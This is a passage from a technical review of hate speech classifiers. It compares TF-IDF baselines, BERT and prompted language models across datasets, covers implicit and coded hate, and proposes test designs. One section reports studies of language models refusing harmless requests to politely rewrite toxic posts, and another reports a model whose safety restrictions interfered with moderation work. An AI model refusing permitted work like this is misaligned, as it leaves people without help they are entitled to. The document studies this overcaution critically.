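| No author in both training and test parts | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| HatEval tweets | 47.5 | 47.2 |

The first two rows show results for three classes, and the last two show results for only two, hateful and harmless. Comparing the published scores with those of a properly tested TF-IDF classifier would have made the neural networks look 15 to 20 points better than they were.

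The third row shows how much a tweet's author matters. Arango and colleagues found that two users wrote 65% of the hateful tweets still available to download. They estimate that a program that recognised only those two users would have a macro-F1 of 87%. Recomputing from their percentages gives about 84%, still higher than either corrected system's score. The new-author test is harsh, however, because one person wrote nearly all the racist tweets, so a model has almost none by anyone else to learn from.

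As a remedy, they limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from the Davidson data. On HatEval, F1 for the hateful class rose from 21 to 53 for the first system and from 22 to 62 for the second. Much of that gain came from labeling more tweets as hateful, whether or not they were. The share of harmless tweets classified correctly fell from 95.9% to 42.4% for the first system and from 93.5% to 32.5% for the second. Average recall across the two classes hardly changed for the first system (54.2% to 53.4%) and rose from 53.3% to 59.9% for the second.

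### TF-IDF and BERT on unfamiliar data

If BERT captured the meaning of hate speech better than word counts do, we would expect its lead to grow on new data, where cues from how the original posts were collected no longer help. Few studies have tested this. *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck, 2019) compared a TF-IDF SVM with BERT on four Twitter datasets and found gaps of 1.4 to 6.7 points of macro-F1. But only BERT was then trained on one dataset and tested on another, with all labels reduced to abusive or not abusive.

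| BERT trained on | Waseem and Hovy | Davidson | Founta | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | **0.876** | 0.530 | 0.582 | 0.598 |
| Davidson | 0.693 | **0.935** | 0.916 | 0.685 |
| Founta | 0.605 | 0.756 | **0.934** | 0.745 |
| OLID | 0.627 | 0.731 | 0.916 | **0.774** |

Each column is one test set, with the score on a model's own dataset in bold. Models trained on the Davidson or OLID tweets score less than 2 points lower on Founta than a model trained on Founta. Transfer to and from the Waseem and Hovy data is poor. Only 17 of that dataset's 1,972 racist tweets were still available for download by the time of the study, so these results are almost entirely about sexism. Swamy and colleagues conclude that models trained on datasets with a larger share of abusive posts generalise better, but with only four datasets, many other differences could explain the result.

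Wiegand and colleagues had moved FastText between two of the same datasets, which allows a rough comparison with BERT:

| Training data | Test data | FastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | the same | 80.5 | 87.6 |
| Founta | the same | 87.3 | 93.4 |
| Founta | Waseem and Hovy | 64.8 | 60.5 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Founta | 60.9 | 58.2 |

BERT leads by 6 or 7 points on familiar data and trails by 3 or 4 on unfamiliar data. However, the two teams had different versions of both datasets. Swamy and colleagues lacked the racist tweets and kept Founta's spam, so this is only weak evidence that BERT's lead may disappear on unfamiliar data.

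*How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) has the most direct comparison. DistilBERT and a TF-IDF logistic regression were trained on hate speech against some groups and tested on hate speech against others. DistilBERT consistently scored at least 0.1 F1 higher, and both models did poorly on similar transfers. The paper gives detailed scores only for DistilBERT, so it is unclear whether the gap between the models widened on the new groups.

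In Kennedy and colleagues' newspaper test, BERT's advantage over a bag-of-words model nearly vanished after training on Gab but was large after training on Stormfront. Together, these studies don't show a consistent change in the gap.

More pretraining on abusive text doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Improving Cross-Domain Hate Speech Generalizability with Emotion Knowledge* (2023) compares BERT with fBERT, a version trained further on offensive tweets. On a dataset of offensive Reddit comments, BERT models trained on other data scored on average 33.9% lower than one trained on those comments, and for fBERT the drop was 33.7%. On the Waseem and Hovy tweets, the drop was 16.0% for BERT and 22.4% for fBERT.

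### A shortcut or a different definition

A model can fail on a new dataset without using any shortcut, because the annotators there may define "hateful" differently. Suppose a model has learned to flag tweets that are hateful or offensive and does so without error on the Davidson dataset, but we score it as a detector of hateful tweets only. It flags 20,620 tweets, of which 1,430 are hateful, so its F1 for the hateful class is 0.13 and its macro-F1 is 0.22.

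Real definitions differ in less extreme ways. For Waseem and Hovy, using a racist or sexist slur was enough to make a tweet racist or sexist, while Davidson and colleagues told their annotators that no word was enough by itself. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) compared ten definitions from international bodies, civil society and social media platforms. All of them involve hostility towards a protected group, but four don't mention dehumanisation or stereotyping.

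The football tweets are a clear case of a shortcut because Wiegand and colleagues judged the new tweets themselves, so the definition stayed roughly the same. Researchers can also keep the definition fixed by staying within one dataset and changing the group under attack or the subject. *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer* distinguishes this kind of transfer from transfer between datasets made by different researchers, since "cross-domain" often refers to the second kind.

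Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko tried to separate the two causes. They trained BERT on Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic (likely to make someone leave a discussion) or harmless, and tested it on tweets. More than half of the harmless comments were about matters specific to Wikipedia, such as editing and copyright, so they also trained a second model without those comments. The table shows the percentage of each kind of tweet that BERT classified correctly, with "toxic" as the correct label for any abusive tweet.

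| Tweets | All comments | Without harmless Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|
| Founta, abusive | 94% | 96% |
| Founta, hateful | 62% | 67% |
| Waseem and Hovy, racist | 35% | 40% |
| Waseem and Hovy, sexist | 26% | 30% |
| Founta, normal | 96% | 97% |

Correcting the topics improved every row by 1 to 5 points, which is much less than the difference between the 94% for abusive tweets and the 26% for sexist ones. Founta's "abusive" class covers general rudeness and is close in meaning to "toxic", while "sexist" is narrower, so definitions probably explain part of the difference. But many sexist tweets contain no abusive words, which makes them harder to detect under any definition. The sexist tweets that fell under an openly offensive topic were all classified correctly.

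The overall macro-F1 in this experiment was about 0.90 despite the failure on racist and sexist tweets, because those tweets make up a small part of the test set.

*xList-Hate* offers another way to estimate how much definitions matter. Girón and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and larger language models on three datasets and tested each model on four other datasets. They also tried a checklist, in which a language model answers ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the writer is only quoting hate, and a small decision tree learns to combine the answers. The scores are AUC, so differences in cut-off don't affect them. "Other" is the average over the other datasets.

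| Training data | BERT: own | BERT: other | Gemma 3 27B: own | Gemma 3 27B: other | Gemma checklist: own | Gemma checklist: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.869 | 0.742 | 0.913 | 0.889 | 0.846 | 0.870 |
| HateXplain | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.915 | 0.864 | 0.837 | 0.883 |
| Stormfront | 0.845 | 0.665 | 0.950 | 0.862 | 0.900 | 0.846 |

BERT and the fine-tuned Gemma were trained on the same labels and tested under the same changes in definition, but BERT lost 13 to 18 points and Gemma only 2 to 9. Different definitions therefore can't account for most of BERT's loss. BERT must also have relied more on features of its training data, or learned too little about the language of the other datasets. HateCheck, one of the test sets, may have been in Gemma's pretraining data, but when it is excluded BERT still loses 10 to 18 points and Gemma 3 to 12.

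The checklist transferred better than the fine-tuned Gemma after training on HateXplain and slightly worse after training on the other two datasets. Girón and colleagues put more weight on relative AUC, a model's AUC on other data divided by its AUC on its own data, where the checklist usually wins. A low score on a model's own data raises this measure. The best relative AUC in the paper, 194%, came from a DeBERTa model whose AUC on its own HateXplain test posts was 0.149, far worse than guessing.

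The experiments include no TF-IDF model, so it remains unknown how a word counter would compare on the same transfers.

### Words that change their meaning

Even when the platform and the definition of hate speech stay the same, a classifier can get worse as language changes. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study in which hate speech models lost more than 10 to 15% of their macro-F1 on posts written long after the training data. It also releases a lexicon of 19 English words that have gained a derogatory meaning while keeping a neutral one. "Snowflake" can refer to the weather or insult someone's political views, and "curry" can be a dish or a slur.

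TF-IDF will miss the insult "snowflake" if most of the training posts with the word are about winter, and may flag weather reports if most are about politics. BERT can use the surrounding words to tell the meanings apart, but only if its training data included the newer one. Both models can therefore fail on a new insult of this kind, and the gap between them may not change.

This kind of failure is hard to classify as a shortcut. In 2010, there was good evidence for a model to learn that "snowflake" is harmless, unlike for a model to learn that "football" indicates sexism. Both models will score worse on test data from a later year.

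*HALTT* doesn't test any classifiers, and its list of 19 words is far from complete. Franzese and colleagues narrowed over 21,000 candidates to 522, then had two Gemini 3 models judge these in the roles of an early twentieth-century linguist and a modern one. Repeated runs of the same model agreed on only about 20% of the words they selected, so another attempt might well have given a different list. All 19 words moved from neutral to derogatory, which the researchers attribute to their historical source, newspapers from 1770 to 1964 that rarely printed offensive language. The list therefore lacks slurs that the targeted groups have since reclaimed, although a classifier trained on older posts would probably flag them wrongly.

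## Hate without slurs, and the record of large language models

Hateful posts without slurs or swear words can test what contextual models have learned. If BERT relies mainly on hateful words, its lead over TF-IDF should shrink or vanish on these posts, because neither model can use those words. If BERT uses the rest of the sentence, its lead should grow, because the posts lack TF-IDF's best cues but still contain BERT's.

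Implicit hate speech uses sarcasm, stereotypes and coded references instead of slurs. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy, which found that only 17 of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025 fully addressed implicit hate.

### The Latent Hatred tweets

For *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) collected 4.7 million tweets from the timelines of US hate groups and kept those with words typical of each group's ideology. They removed every tweet that Davidson and colleagues' classifier marked as offensive, and any that contained a word from either of two lists of swear words and hate terms. Crowd workers labelled about 19,000 of the remaining tweets. In the finished dataset, 3% of the hateful tweets contain a swear word, compared with 70% in the Davidson data and 74% in the Founta data.

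The table shows how well several classifiers separated implicit hate from harmless tweets. The three SVMs and two BERT models were trained on part of the dataset, while the first two classifiers were not.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues' classifier | 39.9 | 48.6 | 43.8 | 54.6 |
| Perspective | 50.1 | 61.3 | 55.2 | 63.7 |
| SVM, word counts | 61.4 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 72.7 |
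| SVM, TF-IDF | 59.5 | 68.8 | 63.9 | 71.6 |
| SVM, GloVe vectors | 56.5 | 65.3 | 60.6 | 69.0 |
| BERT | 72.1 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 78.3 |
| BERT, extra paraphrased tweets | 67.8 | 73.2 | 70.4 | 77.5 |

ElSherief and colleagues call the precision figures macro averages, but all seven rows are consistent with scores for the hateful class alone if about 36% of the test tweets were hateful. In that case, TF-IDF wrongly flagged about 27% of the harmless tweets and BERT about 15%.

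BERT still clearly leads TF-IDF, by 5.0 points of F1 and 6.7 points of accuracy, averaged over five training runs. Whether the lead grew depends on the measure. Labeling every tweet harmless would be about 64% accurate, and TF-IDF improves on that by 8 points and BERT by 15. Word counts therefore explain about 55% of BERT's gain here, compared with 76% on HateXplain and 96% on the Qian data. Part of that difference comes from the cut-off, since the TF-IDF classifier flagged 42% of the tweets when only 36% were hateful, which lowered its accuracy.

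The lead on the Latent Hatred tweets is unremarkable in F1 points. Kennedy and colleagues' BERT led a bag-of-words model by 8 points on Gab posts and 10 on Stormfront posts. ElSherief and colleagues found swear words in 28% of hateful Gab posts and 8% of hateful Stormfront posts. If the lead grew steadily as swear words became rarer, it should have been largest on the Latent Hatred tweets, where they are rarest.

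ElSherief and colleagues take BERT's higher precision as evidence of "a compositional understanding beyond simple keyword-matching". The higher precision could also come from better representations of single words. The GloVe row is some evidence against this, because GloVe vectors also encode word meanings learned in pretraining, and the SVM using them did worse than the one using plain word counts. But GloVe vectors are much cruder than what BERT learns in pretraining, so the comparison doesn't rule this explanation out.

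### Word cues that survive the filter

The filter removed only offensive words and left group names, hashtags and each hate group's favourite subjects, which may explain how a word counter reached an F1 of 64 without slurs. ElSherief and colleagues used focused sampling, choosing tweets by 25 typical words for each ideology, so some of those words may predict hate as "football" did in the Waseem and Hovy data. BERT seems to have used such cues too. Its false alarms included harmless tweets with identity terms, and it wrongly linked all talk of diversity with white grievance.

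The way the dataset was expanded may also have helped BERT. Some types of implicit hate were rare, so ElSherief and colleagues added tweets that a BERT classifier had picked out and posts from two other datasets, and experts labelled the additions. The last column shows how often the BERT model trained with paraphrases misclassified each type as harmless.

| Type of implicit hate | Tweets | Share added later | Missed by BERT |
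|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement | 1,269 | 7% | 36.3% |
| White grievance | 1,538 | 5% | 29.6% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | 1,133 | 9% | 23.3% |
| Claims of inferiority | 863 | 72% | 12.3% |
| Irony | 797 | 83% | 9.3% |
| Threats and intimidation | 666 | 91% | 5.5% |

BERT rarely missed the types that consist mostly of added posts. Irony is probably not so much easier to detect than incitement. ElSherief and colleagues warn that the tweets BERT picked might be easier to classify and that posts from other datasets might contain spurious cues. Without the added posts, BERT's score would probably be lower, and its lead might be different.

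They also read 100 hateful tweets that this model missed. In a quarter of them, the hate depended on how a person or group was framed, such as in a headline that includes the religion of three convicts. In another 19%, it depended on an unstated link between clauses, as in "I like him and he's white", and 15% contained coded symbols. Besides word order, detecting these tweets requires knowing what a hate group's abbreviation stands for, or why someone would mention that a man is white.

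Nge and colleagues later ran both kinds of model on the same collection. Delta TF-IDF had a macro-F1 of 0.412, DistilBERT 0.444 and gpt-oss-20b 0.483. Delta TF-IDF trailed the other two by 3 and 7 points, slightly more than on their Gab and Reddit data, as we would expect if the gap grows when posts contain no slurs. However, Delta TF-IDF's AUC was 0.312 and DistilBERT's 0.400, so both ranked posts worse than chance. Something probably went wrong in the training or scoring, so these gaps are weak evidence.

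### Hostility rewritten as an argument

Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, went further and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, rewrite hateful posts as calm arguments. The procedure starts from a hostile conclusion, such as "[GROUP] should be expelled", and works backwards:

1. The model picks a general rule that would justify the conclusion, such as that people should control whatever causes harm.
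2. It adds the premise that the rule needs, here that [GROUP] harm the community.
3. It replaces the premise with two statements that suggest it. One is a widely shared belief (groups that increase crime harm the community) and the other a claim about the target ([GROUP] increase crime in our town).

Only the two statements from the last step appear in the finished text, so readers have to draw the hostile conclusion themselves. At each step the program generates several candidates and keeps those with the highest value of

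score = log(effect / cost)

Effect is high when a separate model predicts that one statement supports the next. Cost is high when the wording is surprising, repetitive or hard to connect to the argument. Two hate speech classifiers filter out openly hateful candidates.

Each of the 4,745 arguments also has two vaguer versions. One replaces the group's name with a coded reference. The other turns the argument into a social media post with disclaimers, such as that the writer has nothing against anyone's beliefs. Su and colleagues tested twelve models, and the table shows the percentage of texts that some of them flagged as hateful.

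| Model | Original posts | Arguments | Coded group name | Disguised posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT (IMSyPP version) | 77.9 | 38.0 | 30.4 | 17.0 |
| HateRoBERTa | 68.9 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 82.2 | 61.1 | 37.0 | 10.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7 | 48.9 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0 | 35.7 | 18.4 | 24.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
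| GPT-5 mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Average of all twelve | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

The drop is large, but the way Su and colleagues chose the texts exaggerates it. They kept an original post only if at least eight of eleven detectors flagged it, and several of those detectors are among the twelve tested models. They also discarded rewritten texts that hate speech classifiers could recognise. BERT-type detectors would have done badly on the remaining texts almost regardless of what they had learned.

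It is also debatable whether many of the rewritten texts are hateful. Three annotators checked 500 sets, and a majority of them judged 85% of the arguments, 76% of the versions with coded names and 64% of the disguised posts to be hateful. Someone who always agreed with that majority would flag only about 64% of the disguised posts, so GPT-5 mini's 50% should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%. A moderator could reasonably leave up one argument in the dataset, which is that institutions often ban clothing that promotes an ideology and that several secular states have rejected headscarves.

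Su and colleagues also gave the models the hidden steps. With the premise added, Qwen3 4B flagged 92.4% of the disguised posts instead of 23.0%. They conclude that models fail because they can't reconstruct the missing reasoning. But the premise is a hostile statement, such as "[GROUP] harm our community", so a model that recognises only open hostility would improve too.

A smaller test that adds matched harmless texts is more informative. GPT-5 mini was 72.6% accurate on it, DeepSeek-V3.1 62.3% and gpt-oss-20b 55.1%. Annotators agreed with the intended labels on 85.7% of a balanced sample, so these models seem to miss hostility that people can see. But *SoftHateBench* has no word-count baseline, so it doesn't establish whether their advantage over TF-IDF is larger on such texts.

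### Models that never saw the labels

A prompted language model gets instructions and a post but no labelled examples, so it can't learn from a dataset's labels that "football" means sexism or that a phrase typical of Gab means hate. If it still scores well, that is better evidence that the labels follow from what the posts mean than a high score from a model trained on those labels. However, it may have learned other shortcuts in pretraining or safety training, and it may have seen a public benchmark before.

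On the Latent Hatred tweets, Su and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 79.6 for GPT-5 mini, 74.7 for gpt-oss-20b and 73.2 for DeepSeek-V3.1. Converted to the same measure, the 2021 results are about 76 for BERT and 70 for TF-IDF. The test tweets may not be identical, but all three prompted models seem to beat the TF-IDF model, which was trained on thousands of labelled tweets. On HateXplain, where slurs are common, the much newer GPT-6 Sol scored below the trained TF-IDF model. We would expect this contrast if word counts are most competitive where hateful words and the annotators' habits determine the label.

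Benchmarks contain a far higher share of hate than real platforms do. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets, sampled to represent a full day on Twitter in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. GPT-5.1, a 2025 OpenAI model prompted without examples, found most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many harmless ones.

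Much of this low precision arises because hateful tweets are rare. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of hateful tweets and 95% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 tweets, 290 are hateful, and the model catches about 276, but it also flags nearly 5,000 harmless tweets, so only about 5% of its flags are correct. Low precision on real tweets therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on single words.

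Tonneau and colleagues found that the best trained detectors' false alarms were mainly tweets with profane or aggressive language that attacked no protected group. Other false alarms quoted or mentioned hate without endorsing it. The detectors were still useful for ranking tweets, since about half of the hateful ones were in the 3.2% with the highest scores.

### Term lists with a check on meaning

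Even phrases that explicitly call for killing a protected group can mislead without context. Tonneau and colleagues searched all 375 million tweets from one day for nine such phrases. They found 90 matches and judged only five to be genuine calls for killing. The platform could have removed some genuine calls in the ten minutes between posting and collection, though the researchers think it removed very few.

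One remedy is to use a term list to find the word and a language model to classify how the writer used it. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, built lists of derogatory terms from Wiktionary, with 3,904 entries in English. Each entry describes the term's offensive and harmless senses. When a listed term appears, a language model uses the post and the entry to determine which sense applies. The system also prompts the model, without the list, to look for attacks on people's identity. It flags a post if either method flags it.

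These are the results on English tweets, with labels by majority vote:

| Model | Route | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Term list | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | No list | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Both | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama-based, 8 billion parameters | Term list | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Llama-based, 8 billion parameters | No list | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
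| Llama-based, 8 billion parameters | Both | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

With Claude, nearly every tweet the term list flagged was hateful, but the list caught only 29% of the hateful tweets. By subtraction, only the list caught about 13% of them, and only the prompt caught 60%. Derogatory terms therefore cover a fairly small part of the hate in this sample, although the researchers selected it for variety and real tweets may differ.

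Some of the list's contribution comes from how Liartis and colleagues define hate speech. They count a derogatory term as hate speech even when the writer isn't attacking the group, as when someone uses a homophobic [SLUR] to tease a friend. A model prompted to look for attacks on identity would tend to miss such cases, and prompting it to look for derogatory terms as well helped only slightly. They also didn't test matching terms without checking their sense, so the experiment doesn't show how much the check improves precision.

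### Reclaimed slurs and who is speaking

Sometimes the post alone doesn't show which sense applies. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts containing one of three [SLUR]s. At least five members of the affected community had labelled each post, and the majority judged 59% of the uses to be reclaimed. The models date mostly from 2024 and include GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

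The models agreed poorly with the community, with Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been 59% accurate, and only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system beat that, both after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but its developers designed it to screen requests to chatbots, so these posts were unlike its usual input.

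The low agreement may be partly due to a difference in instructions. The annotators were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, while the models' prompts defined reclaimed and derogatory use, apparently without that assumption. Authorship is part of the conversation context, and it can decide the label for a reclaimed [SLUR]. Giving the models the same assumption would show how many of their errors come from the missing information and how many from the word itself.

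Including definitions in the prompt helped some models but made Llama 3.1 worse. Telling ShieldGemma that reclaimed language breaks no rule raised its F1 from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute this gain to a uniform drop in the model's scores, not to better separation of reclaimed from derogatory uses. But the average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so separation may have improved a little.

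The models often disagreed about labels while giving very similar reasons. When the prompt included definitions, they repeated its vocabulary whichever label they chose. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model used the context mentioned in the explanation.

Neutral group names cause fewer problems for the newest models. In Wang and Song's September 2026 tests, differences in false alarms between groups largely disappeared when the rest of the sentence was the same, and the remaining differences came from reclaimed slurs. Older detectors do much worse. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), Perspective correctly flagged 87 machine-written texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508, including praise. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a harmless meme that Claude 3 Haiku and LLaVA-7B both called hateful, apparently because it named a religious group. One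 hand-picked example can't show how often this happens.

### Refusals set off by toxic wording

Safety training can give a language model a shortcut that BERT doesn't have, which is to refuse. Liartis and colleagues replaced the standard Llama 3.1 in their system because its safety restrictions interfered. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) studied such refusals in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* by asking nine models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 27B, to rewrite toxic posts politely while keeping the meaning. The request is harmless, so a model that refuses is reacting to the post instead of the task.

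Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% for Qwen3 30B on the Davidson tweets to 32.5% for Mixtral on HateXplain. These figures include replies that completed the task but added moral advice. The refused posts generally had higher toxicity scores than average. The share of posts about nationality was 1.63 times as high among refusals as among all posts. The ratio was 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender and sex.

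Im and colleagues conclude that swear words matter less than toxicity, because only about half of the Davidson tweets that the models refused to rewrite contained a swear word. We can't conclude this without knowing how common swear words are in the tweets that the models did rewrite. The toxicity scores also come from another trained classifier, which may depend on particular words.

Their translation experiment is better evidence that wording matters. They translated English posts into Chinese, had the model rewrite them in Chinese, and translated the results back into English. Refusals fell from 11.8% to 1.1%. The hateful meaning should largely survive translation, so many of the refusals must have depended on the language of the post, perhaps because the models had more safety training in English.

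## How to design a test that separates word cues from context

A researcher can find out where BERT's lead over TF-IDF comes from by adding one ability at a time to a very simple baseline and testing each version on posts where single words do little to predict the label.

### A series of baselines

| Step | Model | What the gain over the previous step measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always predicts the commonest class | Nothing, this is the floor |
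| 2 | Flags any post with a word from a slur list | How well listed slurs predict the label |
| 3 | Single-word TF-IDF | All other word cues, such as identity terms and topics |
| 4 | Step 3 plus word pairs and runs of characters | Short-range word order and odd spellings |
| 5 | Step 4 plus averaged word vectors | Pretrained knowledge of single words |
| 6 | Contextual model, trained and tested on shuffled text | Better word knowledge, and words that matter in combination |
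| 7 | The same contextual model on normal text | Word order |

Steps 3 to 5 should use the same linear classifier, and steps 6 and 7 the same pretrained model. Every step needs equally careful tuning on validation posts, because a badly tuned baseline inflates the next step's gain.

Step 4 is easy to skip but can matter a lot. In van Aken and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia comments, logistic regression got a macro-F1 of 0.747 using words and short runs of words, and 0.776 using runs of characters. Their best single neural network got 0.783, which is 3.6 points above the word baseline and 0.7 above the character baseline. On the Davidson tweets, the leads are 4.5 and 2.7 points. These networks date from 2018, so the leads would probably be different for BERT.

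In step 5, the classifier should use the word vectors alongside the TF-IDF features, not in place of them. Averaging the vectors reduces a vocabulary of thousands of words to a few hundred numbers, which may be why the GloVe classifier did worse than plain word counts on the Latent Hatred tweets.

Step 6 needs shuffled text in both training and testing. Pham and colleagues shuffled only the test input, so some predictions may have changed because the text looked unfamiliar. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) describes the opposite mismatch, in which a normally pretrained model learns a task from shuffled sentences and then does badly on normal ones. Shuffling whole words is also better than shuffling word fragments because it keeps misspelled slurs readable.

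The gain at step 7 can understate how much the model uses word order, because a model can often infer the order from the words alone. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* discarded the original order of each sentence, used a search program to put the words into a likely order, and gave the result to BERT classifiers. The classifiers kept at least 94% of their normal accuracy on sentiment tasks and 95% on entailment tasks. Ravishankar and colleagues found that even models trained on shuffled text retain some information about the original order, because sentence length and word frequency are related.

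The gains also depend on the order of the steps. If a post contains both a [SLUR] and "vermin", either word might be enough to classify it, but the gain is attributed to the slur list because that step comes first.

### Two texts with the same words

A weighted sum of single words can't tell "[GROUP] are not vermin, racists are" from its reverse, and neither can any other single-word model. To prove this, take another such pair:

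- "I hate racists, not [GROUP]" (harmless)
- "I hate [GROUP], not racists" (hateful)

Let c(x) be the list of word counts for a text x. A single-word model computes its answer as f(c(x)), where f can be a weighted sum, a decision tree or a deep network. The two texts have the same counts, so f gives them the same answer, which is right for exactly one of them because their correct labels differ.

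The proof applies to TF-IDF with any weighting and to averaged word vectors, since an average ignores order. On a set of such pairs, each of these models gets exactly one text right per pair, so its accuracy is 50%. The same is true of the contextual model in step 6 if the researcher shuffles both texts of a pair into the same order.

The proof doesn't hold for a baseline that also counts pairs of adjacent words, because "hate [GROUP]" occurs only in the hateful text. Giving the two swapped words the same neighbours removes this cue. For example, "I hate the racists here and love the [GROUP] here" contains exactly the same word pairs as the version with "racists" and "[GROUP]" exchanged. A baseline that counts three-word sequences can still tell the two apart.

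A contextual model that passes must be using word order, but it may only be applying a crude rule, such as flagging any group name that closely follows "hate". The pairs should therefore use many different sentence structures.

### Four texts that defeat a weighted sum

Texts with identical words are rather artificial. A linear classifier also fails on more natural sentences, though the bound is weaker. Let b be the classifier's constant, let i, g, h and l be the weights of "I", "[GROUP]", "hate" and "love", and let p be the combined weight of the words "people who attack".

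| Text | Correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate [GROUP]" | hateful | z₁ = b + i + g + h |
| "I love [GROUP]" | harmless | z₂ = b + i + g + l |
| "I hate people who attack [GROUP]" | harmless | z₃ = b + i + g + h + p |
| "I love people who attack [GROUP]" | hateful | z₄ = b + i + g + l + p |

The two hateful texts together contain the same words as the two harmless ones, so

z₁ + z₄ = z₂ + z₃ = 2b + 2i + 2g + h + l + p

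The classifier flags a text when its score is above zero. To get all four texts right, it would need z₁ + z₄ to be above zero and z₂ + z₃ to be zero or less. The two sums are equal, so it gets at least one wrong.

A word baseline can get three of the four cases right. With h = 1, l = −1, p = 2 and everything else zero, the scores are 1, −1, 3 and 1, and the only error is flagging the person who objects to attacks on [GROUP].

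This bound applies only to linear classifiers, because a network with a hidden layer can respond to the combination of "hate" and "attack". A report on such a test therefore has to specify the classifier and the features.

### What length scaling and word pairs change

TF-IDF alone doesn't affect the bound, because each word occurs at most once per text here and idf just multiplies each word's weight by a constant. But many programs also divide each text's TF-IDF vector by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) so that long posts don't get larger scores.

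The bound still holds if "hate" and "love" are equally common in the collection. In that case, the first two texts have the same length n, and the other two have the same length m. Let H and L be what "hate" and "love" add to the score before dividing by length. Getting the first two texts right requires (H − L) / n to be positive, and getting the other two right requires (H − L) / m to be negative. Both cannot hold, because n and m are positive.

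The proof no longer holds if one of the verbs is rarer. Suppose the idf is 1 for "[GROUP]" and "hate", 2 for "love" and "attack", and 0 for the other words. Let the weights be 10 for "[GROUP]", 5 for "hate", 6 for "love" and 4.5 for "attack", with b = −10.

| Text | Sum before scaling | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate [GROUP]" | 15 | 1.41 | 0.61 |
| "I love [GROUP]" | 22 | 2.24 | −0.16 |
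| "I hate people who attack [GROUP]" | 24 | 2.45 | −0.20 |
| "I love people who attack [GROUP]" | 31 | 3.00 | 0.33 |

All four answers are right, although this classifier treats "love" as a stronger sign of hate than "hate". It gets them right only because of the differences in length.

Turning off length scaling closes the loophole. So does adding a second set of four texts in which the hostile verb is the rarer one, perhaps "loathe" and "like". The loophole requires a negative b when the friendly verb is rarer and a positive b when the hostile verb is rarer. A classifier has only one b, so it gets at most seven of the eight texts right.

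A linear classifier can exceed the four-text bound more easily with word pairs. It can give large positive weights to "hate [GROUP]", which occurs only in the first text, and "love people", which occurs only in the fourth. Adding "all" after the verb, as in "I hate all [GROUP]" and "I hate all people who attack [GROUP]", restores the bound for word pairs. In general, restoring it for runs of up to n words takes n − 1 such words.

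### Real posts that the word baseline gets wrong

Invented sentences may be unlike anything people post, so the test also needs real posts. It could be misleading to collect only the test posts that TF-IDF gets wrong and count how many of them BERT gets right.

That count can mislead badly. In the earlier invented example, BERT led by one point and the models disagreed on 210 posts. BERT correctly classified 110 of the 200 posts that TF-IDF got wrong (55%), but TF-IDF also correctly classified 100 of the 190 that BERT got wrong (53%), so the 55% doesn't show real progress on hard posts. A coin toss would get about half of TF-IDF's errors right, while TF-IDF scores 0% on them by definition.

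A fairer comparison uses two word baselines, each trained on a different half of the training posts. The first selects the hard posts, and the second provides the score for BERT to beat.

Mislabelled posts make up a larger share of a hard subset, meaning the posts a word baseline gets wrong, than of the whole test set. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the baseline gives the true answer for 80% of posts, whether or not the label is correct. It makes 190 real errors on the 950 correctly labelled posts. On the other 50 it gives the true answer 40 times, and each of those counts as an error. The hard subset therefore has 230 posts, of which 17% are mislabelled, compared with 5% of the whole test set. A perfect model would score only 83% on it.

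*Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) examined a sample of errors made by several methods for marking the toxic words in a post. The labels were doubtful for 40.9% of these errors on HateXplain and 23.5% on a second dataset.

### Adversarial filtering

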